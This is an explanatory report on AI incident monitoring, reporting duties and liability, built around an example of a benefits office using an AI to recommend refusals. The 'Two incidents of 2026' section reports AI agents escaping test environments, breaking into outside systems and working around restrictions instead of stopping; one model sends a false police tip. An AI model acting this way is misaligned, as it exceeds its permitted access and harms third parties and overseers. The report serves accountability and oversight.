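Staff can investigate a failure only if they know what the system did. For each application, the office should record the documents as the system received them, the system version, the recommendation, the caseworker's decision and the time. Under the AI Act, deployers must keep the automatic logs they control from a high-risk system for at least six months. Six months is a short period for investigating a rare failure. The system in the example wrongly refuses about 10 people in that time, so an office that deleted older logs could trace only about 10 of the 50. The office could avoid this at little expense by adding the system version and the recommendation to the permanent case file.

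Records also have to be easy to search. *OpenAI's cleanup signals a shift to outside oversight* (Linford, 2026) reports that OpenAI had to review 50 petabytes of data, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day, after its AI agents gained unauthorised access to outside systems.

Alarms that detect changes in a system's inputs can reveal a problem before anybody complains, but they miss faults that occur when the inputs look normal. Slow effects on society need their own indicators. Complaints fill some of these gaps, but only if people know that a system was used in the decision and where to report a mistake. The office could include both facts in every refusal letter. It should also accept reports from landlords, employers and its own caseworkers, who may notice a misread document when the applicant doesn't.

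When someone reports a failure, staff should save the system version and its logs before anyone makes repairs. They can then try to reproduce the failure, change one detail at a time to find the cause, and search old cases for the same pattern. After the software is corrected, the people it harmed still need new decisions.

Offices that share what they find can detect a fault far sooner than any one of them could alone. If 100 offices of the same size used the system and passed every complaint to the company, the company would receive its first report after about nine days instead of 912. If an office corrects its own cases without reporting the fault, the other 99 offices will still have it.

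### What the AI Act requires after launch

Article 72 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to carry out post-market monitoring, which means collecting and analysing data on how the systems perform throughout their lifetime. Providers must have a written plan for this. Much of the data has to come from deployers, who must monitor the systems themselves and immediately tell the provider about serious incidents.

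Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires a provider to report a serious incident to the authorities as soon as it establishes a link between the incident and its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days if somebody has died, and two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement (a breach of EU law that harms people in several countries). A provider that does not yet have all the facts may send an incomplete report first.

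The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and correct the problem. It must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause. The authority has seven days from the notification to take appropriate measures.

A wrongful refusal counts as a serious incident if it breaches obligations that protect fundamental rights. Systematic refusal of people from one ethnic group would probably qualify, but a single refusal over a misread date might not. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, reports broad criticism from industry that many terms in the definition of a serious incident are vague or undefined.

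Guidance on such questions was due by 2 August 2025. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) presented a draft on 26 September that year and invited comments until 7 November. Latham & Watkins, another law firm, expected the final version to apply from 2 August 2026, but no final version appears to have come out by early December.

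It is also unclear when Article 73 starts to apply to the benefits office's system. The online text gives 2 August 2026, but the article covers only high-risk systems, and the July amendment postponed most duties for systems like this one to 2 December 2027. The office can avoid the question by writing the same reporting deadlines into its contract with the company.

All these deadlines start when somebody learns of the incident. In the example, the authority would hear of the first wrongful refusal after an average of 912 + 15 = 927 days, if it counted as serious. Cutting the deadline from 15 days to three would reduce this average to 915 days. Random checks of refusals would reduce it to 170 days without any change in the law.

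### General-purpose models and American state laws

Separate rules apply to general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and often form the basis of other companies' products. Under Article 55, providers of the most capable ones must track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026) states that the AI Office's powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models begin on 2 August 2026.

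The Commission has published a separate reporting template for these providers. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the template makes clear that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which matters because fear of liability discourages reporting.

*OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) describes a report that the law did not clearly require. OpenAI filed it after its agents took over a dormant German wiki and filled it with messages. Nobody died, no critical infrastructure failed, and it is hard to see serious harm to property or a breach of fundamental rights. Hennis also points out that the voluntary Code of Practice for providers like OpenAI covers near misses, which the Act does not mention. Signatories must reassess their safety framework if near misses suggest that the risks are no longer acceptable.

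No US federal law clearly requires companies to report that an AI agent has escaped its test environment, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026). Some states have rules for developers of the most advanced models.

| Rule | Who reports | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | 15 days; 10 after a death; two for the cases described above |
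| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Without undue delay |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York, RAISE Act, and Illinois, SB 315, both from early 2027 | Developers of frontier models | 72 hours |

The three state laws use essentially the same narrow definition of an incident. Fischer and Presta find that no escape so far has clearly met it, so the shorter deadlines in New York and Illinois may make little difference.

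### Two incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped their closed environments and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI published a technical report, let the evaluation group METR investigate, and reported the breach to the AI Office. OpenAI was more open than most companies have been after an incident, but the AI Office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation.

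It is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the breach, because it led to no death, injury, disruption of critical infrastructure or serious harm to property. The Commission's guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but they are not binding. In November, four months after the breach, the Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had had, where these affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

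Anthropic had published its own account on 9 October, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. During tests and internal work, its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

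In July, for example, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip was marked as spam. Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, a delay that the police called "unacceptable".

A complaint channel would hardly have helped here, because the police had no obvious way to know that an AI had sent the tip. Only the company's own records could show that. The benefits office has a similar problem wherever its system sends data to others. If the system passed a false suspicion to the fraud unit, the unit would treat it as an ordinary referral, and the applicant might never hear of it. Staff should therefore regularly check a sample of what the system sends out against the files it is based on.

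In other cases in 2026, companies knew about an incident but delayed reporting it. OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached a Medicare statistics portal, and did so by emailing a general public inbox. It later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Google waited nearly two months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when a newspaper asked.

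OpenAI did not discover or disclose two more incidents that it rated "critical" until months later (Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). In September, it introduced a framework for reporting cases in which its models act against their developers' intentions, and disclosed six more incidents (Wheatley (2026), in *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*). A long list of incidents is weak evidence that a company's models are worse than others, since a company that searches its logs carefully will find more to report.

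### Reporting in aviation and medicine

Aviation has tried to protect people who report mistakes. Since 1976, American pilots, air traffic controllers and others have been able to report mistakes and near misses confidentially to NASA, which cannot punish them. The US aviation regulator generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within 10 days. AI companies in the EU have less protection. Even if a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, it goes to the European Commission, which can fine them up to 3% of their worldwide turnover.

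Experience in medicine suggests that neither a legal duty nor goodwill can be relied on to get incidents reported. In 1986, US congressional auditors found that fewer than 1% of the problems hospitals had with medical devices reached the regulator. The law later made reporting compulsory for hospitals, so this figure does not describe today's system. Hazell and Shakir's 2006 review of 37 studies found that, in the median study, 94% of medicines' side effects went unreported.

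Nobody knows whether people report AI failures more or less often than this. A patient with a rash knows something is wrong, while someone who loses a benefit may assume the decision was correct. If 6% of those affected reported wrongful refusals, the benefits office would still wait 304 days for its first report.

### Estimating incidents that nobody reported

Capture-recapture is a way to estimate how many incidents do not appear in any record. Biologists developed it to count animals by marking some, releasing them and seeing how many of the next catch are marked. The benefits office could use the same calculation that applies to two teams searching for security flaws.

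Suppose the office has recorded 120 wrongful refusals, local advice centres have recorded 80, and 24 are on both lists. The office's list contains 24 of the advice centres' 80 cases, or 30%. If the lists are independent, it should contain about 30% of all cases, so the estimated total is 120 / 0.3 = 400. The two lists contain 120 + 80 − 24 = 176 different cases, which leaves about 224 on neither list. The true total could be anywhere from about 280 to 500 because of chance alone.

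Shared sources make the estimate too low. Suppose the advice centres learned from the office about 12 of the 24 cases on both lists. Without those, they would have found 68 cases, including 12 on the office's list, and the estimate would be 120 × 68 / 12 = 680. Easily noticed cases also lower the estimate, as easily found security flaws do.

The estimate can also be too high. Someone who gets help from an advice centre may not bother to complain to the office, and a misspelt name can make one case look like two. Both reduce the overlap, which raises the estimate.

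Researchers in other fields have had the same problems. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) estimates that records cover between 53% and 72% of fatal incidents on that route. Its model allows for shared influences such as bad weather, but some dependence between sources may remain. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026), which describes a collection of aviation accident records, had to abandon its estimate because the collection already included the two lists that the researchers had planned to compare it with. No statistical correction can make those lists independent of the collection.

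The method may also help when an AI system's own logs are incomplete. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) applies it to the actions of AI agents, so far only with synthetic data.

The benefits office can create a nearly independent list through its random checks, since they select cases regardless of who complained. If the checks find 20 wrongful refusals and one of those 20 people had complained, the reporting rate is about 5%, though with such small numbers it could easily be 1% or 20%. To estimate this rate, staff should check refusals whose appeal deadline has passed, because correcting a recent one would remove the person's reason to complain and make the rate look too low.

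### What incident databases can show

Public databases collect AI incidents from many organisations, mostly through news reports. In spring 2026, the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents and the OECD's monitor held 9,218, plus 5,312 hazards, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026). The two define incidents differently, and the OECD's automated collection also picks up articles about general patterns rather than single events. The difference between the totals therefore does not measure how many incidents the smaller database missed.

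A rising count of reported incidents does not prove that AI is causing more harm. The OECD (2025) noted that incidents were getting more media attention but had fallen as a share of all AI news. The AI Incident Database added 148 entries between May and July 2026, but *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) warns that clusters among them partly reflect what the database's editors chose to research. For example, the many entries from Kosovo came from a deliberate search of local reporting. Some entries also concern events from years earlier.

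Only eight of the 148 entries fall into the group for public-sector power, civil rights and automated decisions by institutions, which includes access to social benefits. This does not mean such failures are rare, since a wrongful refusal sent to one person attracts less attention than a robotaxi on a flooded road.

Companies often fail to disclose the types of risk involved in AI incidents, even after the incidents occur. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, merged three databases into 9,001 incidents and compared them with the risks that 328 companies had described in filings to the US securities regulator. For 1,901 incidents, they had filings from before and after the incident. In half of these cases, the company did not disclose that type of risk either before the incident or in its next filing. The companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents.

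Disclosure depended heavily on who suffered the harm. Company filings mentioned the relevant type of risk for 67% of incidents involving system failures, such as errors and attacks, but for only 2% of incidents that harmed society at large, such as damage to public information or democracy. American law requires companies to disclose risks that matter to investors, and a harm spread over millions of people may never cost the company anything. Allmendinger and colleagues matched incidents to filings by broad type of risk, so a general warning about errors could count as disclosure, and their figures probably overstate how much companies disclosed.

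Incident databases are more useful for finding hazards than for calculating failure rates, because they rarely record how many times people used a system without harm. One incident is enough to show that a failure can happen. The benefits office could search the databases every three months for failures in systems like its own, though finding none would tell it very little. It could add any new failures to its list and test for them.

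### Surveys and country comparisons

Surveys capture incidents that never make the news, but only if organisations notice them and are willing to admit them. The UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* found that 43% of businesses had experienced a breach or attack in the previous year, and warns that hidden attacks may make the true share higher.

In a survey for IBM, 80% of executives said that an AI incident had reached their board or senior leaders in the past year (IBM, *Eight in Ten EMEA Enterprises Escalate AI Incidents to Board or C-Suite*, 2026). Of those organisations, 40% (about a third of the whole sample) changed their AI policy in response. The survey covered 3,221 executives at organisations with at least 1,000 employees in six European countries, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (Nordqvist, *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes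 lag, IBM survey finds*, 2026). Smaller organisations may differ, and nobody audited the answers.

BSI's *Human by Design* (2026) gives a similar figure, with 75% of organisations reporting an AI failure in the past year and 38% having an AI governance programme. BSI also found that 47% had a formal process for managing AI incidents (Mills, 2026, *75% of Businesses Report AI Failures, Breaches, and Bias*). Both IBM and BSI sell services that help companies manage AI, so they stand to gain if the problem looks large. The percentages also count organisations rather than failures, so a company with one wrong chatbot answer counts the same as a company with thousands of wrongful refusals.

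A written process may not work in practice. A survey by ISACA, an association for IT auditors and security staff, found that 71% of organisations had never run an exercise in responding to an AI incident (Mascellino (2026), in *AI Incident Response Readiness Lags Behind AI Adoption, ISACA Finds*). The benefits office could extend its timed reversal of old refusals into such an exercise by starting with an invented complaint and having staff draft a first report to the authorities.

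Governments have similar gaps. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and judged that about two-thirds had fairly stable arrangements for spotting signs of AI risk. About 40% had such arrangements for responding to incidents and reviewing them afterwards, and only about a quarter had them for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The assessment used only public information, so it may underrate countries whose authorities share reports confidentially.

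## Settling who pays for harm nobody foresaw

Reporting an incident does not compensate the people it harmed. Two hundred wrongful refusals a year, at €4,000 each, cause €800,000 of harm. Unless the software company, the office or an insurer pays, the applicants bear that loss.

### Fault-based and strict liability

Under fault-based liability, victims get compensation only if they can show that somebody was careless. Being careful only requires guarding against dangers that people can reasonably foresee, so victims bear the loss when nobody could have foreseen the harm. Under strict liability, the producer pays even if it was careful, though victims usually still have to show that the product was defective.

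The main argument for strict liability is that it gives companies an incentive to look for faults nobody has foreseen. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes liability as a direct financial reason to look for risks before release. Suppose a search for unknown faults would cost a company €300,000 and have a 20% chance of finding one that would otherwise cause €4 million of harm. The search would prevent €800,000 of harm on average. If courts would call the fault unforeseeable, a company under fault-based liability would save nothing by finding it. Under strict liability, it would save an average of €800,000, which is more than the search costs.

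That holds only if the company can pay. If it has €1 million in assets, it cannot lose more than that, so the search would save it only €200,000 on average, less than the search costs. Critics also object that no company can guard against a danger nobody has imagined, but a company can still search more widely, release the system in smaller steps and make it easier to stop.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026), from research that Microsoft helped fund, notes that the law usually holds people responsible for what they can foresee and control. Autonomous AI reduces both foresight and control, and knowledge of the risks is split between developer and user. The paper is about regulation, but its argument that it is unfair to place the whole burden on one party also applies to compensation. The counterargument is that a refused applicant knew and controlled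 even less than the developer or user, and earned nothing from the system.

Strict liability could also discourage useful products. If the system cuts wrongful refusals from 1,000 a year to 200, the company would pay for the 200 but receive nothing for the 800 it prevents. Passing on the €800,000 in compensation would add €4 to the price of each application, and the office might keep its old, worse process instead. But if the office had to compensate people for its caseworkers' mistakes on the same terms, the old process would cost it €20 per application in compensation, and the system would still be the better choice.

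European politicians disagree about whether AI needs new liability rules. In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive that would have made fault-based claims easier to prove, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new rules in October 2026. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act is already a full rulebook. However, the AI Act does not settle who pays, because it gives injured people no right to compensation.

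### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products and counts software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products marketed after 8 December 2026. The original text said after 9 December, which left products marketed on that day covered by neither the new directive nor the old one, and the European Union corrected this in May 2026. An older system can also come under the new rules if an update or its own continued learning changes it substantially.

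Each country has to turn the directive into national law. A survey by the law firm Reed Smith, *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so about four months before the deadline. Germany's parliament passed its law in October. Five days before the deadline, Austria's government had not yet sent parliament a bill, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). Injured people generally cannot rely on a directive against a private company until their country has implemented it, though they may be able to sue the state for the delay.

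A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider foreseeable misuse, the effects of connected products and any ability the product has to keep learning. A warning does not make an unsafe product safe. Poor cybersecurity can make a product defective, and the manufacturer is no less liable because a criminal exploited the weakness. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour also remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

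Claimants must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. If a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes a defect. The court also presumes a defect if the product violates a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, for example because it can't keep the logs the law requires. Where the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The company can contest all of these presumptions.

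### The defence that nobody could have found the defect

Under the development risk defence, a manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Courts judge this by the most advanced knowledge accessible, regardless of what the company knew. If comparing matched files would have revealed a bias, the company could not rely on the defence merely because it never made the comparison.

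Courts have disagreed about who pays when a danger is known but cannot be detected in a particular product. In 1999, a Dutch court accepted the defence for blood infected with HIV that the tests of the time could not detect. Two years later, an English court rejected it for blood infected with hepatitis C, because doctors already knew that some donated blood carried the virus. Prompt injection raises a similar question, because AI companies know that hidden instructions can fool a language model, even if nobody could have predicted the wording of a particular attack. Under the English court's reasoning, the company would have to pay for the harm such an attack caused.

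The defence is also weaker for as long as the manufacturer can supply updates, because it still controls the product. Suppose researchers publish a new kind of attack in 2029 and somebody uses it against the benefits system in 2030. If the company could still update the system, it could hardly argue that the weakness was undiscoverable only because nobody knew of it at launch in 2027.

A manufacturer also cannot avoid liability by showing that the defect arose only after the sale if the cause was software under its control or a missing security update. But if the benefits office received an update and did not install it, the company would normally not be liable for the missing protection.

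Countries may keep existing laws that remove the development risk defence, if they notify the Commission by 9 December 2026. They may also remove it for further categories of product, but only where the public interest justifies this and the measure is proportionate. Reed Smith reports these positions:

- Finland continues to exclude the defence for all products, including software.
- Hungary limits it for medicines that patients use as instructed.
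- Germany keeps it, except for genetic engineering products.

Luxembourg excluded the defence under the old directive, but had made no known public progress on the new one when Reed Smith did its survey. None of the exceptions in the survey is specific to AI. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026), another law firm's review, warns that differences between countries may encourage claimants to choose the most favourable court.

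### What a wrongly refused applicant could claim

The directive allows compensation only for death, injury, property damage and loss of private data, and for their consequences. It doesn't cover most of the harm that a wrongful refusal does to people.

| Loss | Does the directive cover it? | Another possible route |
|---|---|---|
| Missed benefit payments | No | Appeal and back payment |
| Loss of a rented flat | No | Claim against the office under national law |
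| Discrimination | Not by itself | Equal-treatment law |
| Exposure of personal data | Not by itself | Data protection law |
| Depression that a doctor diagnoses | Yes, if it affects general health and could need treatment | National injury law |
| Family photos deleted by a faulty upload app | Yes, unless the applicant can restore them for free | National law |

Suppose €50,000 of the €800,000 in annual harm is treatment costs and lost earnings for ten people who developed depression. The directive would cover at most that €50,000. Even those ten people might lose their claims, because a product is defective only if it is unsafe, and the company could argue that an inaccurate recommendation makes its system unfit for its purpose rather than unsafe.

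If they won, they could claim from the company, and also from the supplier of its language model if the fault lay in the model. The caseworker's mistake in following the recommendation would not reduce what the company owed them. The directive usually doesn't apply to the benefits office, unless the office built the system, put its own name on it or substantially changed it.

Time limits matter for rare faults. Victims have three years to sue after they learn, or should have learned, of the damage, the defect and the responsible company. The right to sue normally expires ten years after the product came onto the market, or 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear. The directive is poorly suited to slow effects on society. A caseworker's lost skill, for example, is not an injury, and no single company caused it.

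### US proposals in December 2026

Congress has not passed a general AI liability law, so American victims rely mostly on existing state law. Some courts now treat AI as a product. In *Garcia v. Character.AI*, described in UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*, a court allowed a product liability claim against a chatbot's developer to proceed, but did not rule that the chatbot was defective.

The bills in Congress differ most in how they treat unforeseen harm. The Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft from March 2026, would require developers and deployers to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). Under that duty alone, a victim would bear a loss that nobody could have foreseen. Another Senate draft would impose a duty of care and override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would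 let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

The AI LEAD Act, a bill before the Senate, is closer to product liability. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *New federal legislation proposes product liability standards for AI systems*, people could sue developers over defective design, missing warnings, broken warranties or, under strict liability, unreasonably dangerous defects. A deployer that modified or misused the system could also be liable, but could ask to leave the case if the developer was available and solvent.

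One of the bill's tests is whether a reasonable alternative design existed, which is hard to show for a failure nobody had thought of. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* notes that victims could instead argue that the design was "manifestly unreasonable", a term the bill does not define. The bill would apply to every lawsuit filed after it became law, including lawsuits over earlier harm, so developers could owe money for products they had priced under the old rules.

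Two newer drafts focus on AI agents. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, reports that the bipartisan SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The act would also include civil penalties and let states adopt stronger rules, according to the sponsors' announcement from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

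Liability for unintended actions would suit a case like the break-in at Hugging Face, because the victim would not have to show that OpenAI should have predicted it. It fits the benefits system less well, because that system is meant to recommend refusals, and a company could argue that a wrong refusal was a mistake rather than an unintended action. The draft also concentrates on frontier models, which most suppliers of benefits software do not develop.

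The advocacy group Future of Life Institute (2026) goes further in a model bill that would make frontier developers, but not deployers, strictly liable for catastrophic harm, without requiring proof of a defect. Its separate product liability bill would bar companies from arguing that a model "acted on its own". By contrast, The Fulcrum describes a federal proposal under which developers would not be liable for third parties' misuse and Congress would avoid creating open-ended liability. None of these proposals was law in early December 2026.

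### Why insurers hesitate

Insurance could pay victims even if a small software company went bankrupt, but insurers need to know roughly how often losses occur. By the rule of three, 300 client-years without a claim are consistent with a yearly claim rate anywhere from zero to 1%. For a possible loss of €1 million, the fair premium could therefore be anywhere from almost nothing to €10,000 a year. The system may also change before the insurer has collected enough data to narrow the range.

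Losses that affect many clients at once are a bigger problem. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 clients, each with a 1% chance of losing €1 million in a year. If the losses are independent, the insurer pays about €10 million in a typical year, and its payments exceed €20 million less than once in 500 years. Now suppose all the clients use the same language model, and in one year out of 100 a fault in it costs each of them €1 million. The average yearly loss is still €10 million, but the insurer owes €1 billion in the bad year. Yearly premiums of €10,000 per client would take a century to raise that much.

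Insurers began to exclude AI more explicitly in 2025. W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, drafted an "absolute" exclusion that would bar claims arising from almost any use of AI under several kinds of liability policy. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, prepared optional generative AI exclusions for general liability policies, available from January 2026. AIG also filed exclusions with regulators but said in November 2025 that it had no plans to use them.

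Policies without such an exclusion may have gaps too. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026), a German trade notice, urges insurance brokers to check whether their business clients' existing policies match the new product liability law.

Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025, the Canadian company Armilla introduced a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for losses from AI tools that perform worse than expected. For example, the policy could pay out if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%.

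An insurance policy that pays out only after a ten-point fall would pay nothing if the benefits system wrongly refused everyone who uses the form for foster parents, because they are only about 1% of applicants. The benefits office should check what triggers payment, whether the policy covers claims by applicants or only the office's own losses, and whether one limit applies to all claims from the same fault.

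### Compensation funds and compulsory insurance

A compensation fund can pay people without anyone deciding who was at fault. Since 1988, an American programme has compensated people injured by vaccines, using a tax of 75 cents for each disease that a dose protects against. The EU directive allows but does not require countries to set up funds, preferably without public money, for victims who cannot get compensation because nobody is liable or the liable company is insolvent.

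A fund for benefits decisions could cover the economic losses that the directive leaves out. A levy of €4 per application would raise the €800,000 needed to compensate for 200 wrongful refusals. But a flat levy would give the company no reason to improve.

The levy could instead depend on the upper bound that independent tests put on the failure rate. If 3,000 tests find no failures, the bound is 0.1%, which multiplied by €4,000 gives a levy of €4 per application. If 30,000 tests find none, the levy is 40 cents. The company would then save money by testing more, although somebody would have to check that the test files were representative.

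Compulsory insurance would help compensate victims when the company responsible cannot pay. Drivers in the EU must have it, and American nuclear operators must both buy insurance and contribute to a shared pool after a large accident. Companies would also have to pay premiums for risks they can now leave to their victims. But if no insurer offered cover for a type of AI, compulsory insurance would effectively ban it. A government can prevent this by sharing extreme losses, as the United States has done for terrorism since 2002, but taxpayers then bear part of the risk.

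Iskandar Haykel's report for Americans for Responsible Innovation, *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025), compares ordinary liability, immunity for companies that accept safeguards, and no-fault compensation, and recommends combining them. For the benefits office, that could mean a fund that pays applicants quickly, then recovers the money from the company if the system was defective.

### Whether liability punishes record-keeping

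A company that investigates its near misses creates documents that claimants can use against it. Suppose one supplier has written 50 reports about strange recommendations and another has written none. A court could order the first to hand over its reports, while the second might look safer because it never investigated. Reed Smith warns that disclosure in many EU countries may include advice from a company's own lawyers, and tells clients to review which documents they keep.

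The directive partly counters this incentive. A company cannot establish the undiscoverable-defect defence just by showing that it did not know about the defect, and missing logs can count against it if the law required them. Releasing an update does not by itself prove that the earlier version was defective, so companies have less reason to avoid fixing faults. But these rules give little protection to voluntary investigations, which are the most likely to reveal a failure that nobody has defined.

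A report by Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes immunity as a "carrot" for companies that accept outside audits and disclose their practices. Complete immunity would leave victims to bear their own losses unless a fund compensated them. The Institute for Law & AI instead recommends that Congress require companies to monitor, report and respond to harm after release.

American hospitals have a narrower protection under a 2005 law. Courts generally cannot use the safety analyses that hospitals prepare for specialist patient-safety organisations, but patients can still obtain their medical records. A similar rule for AI could protect a company's written analysis of a near miss while still letting claimants obtain the logs, test results and version history.

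The benefits office could put part of this in its contract now. It could waive contractual penalties for any fault the company reports within ten days, and double them for any fault the company conceals. Applicants would keep their own claims, because the directive does not let a company limit its liability to injured people by contract.
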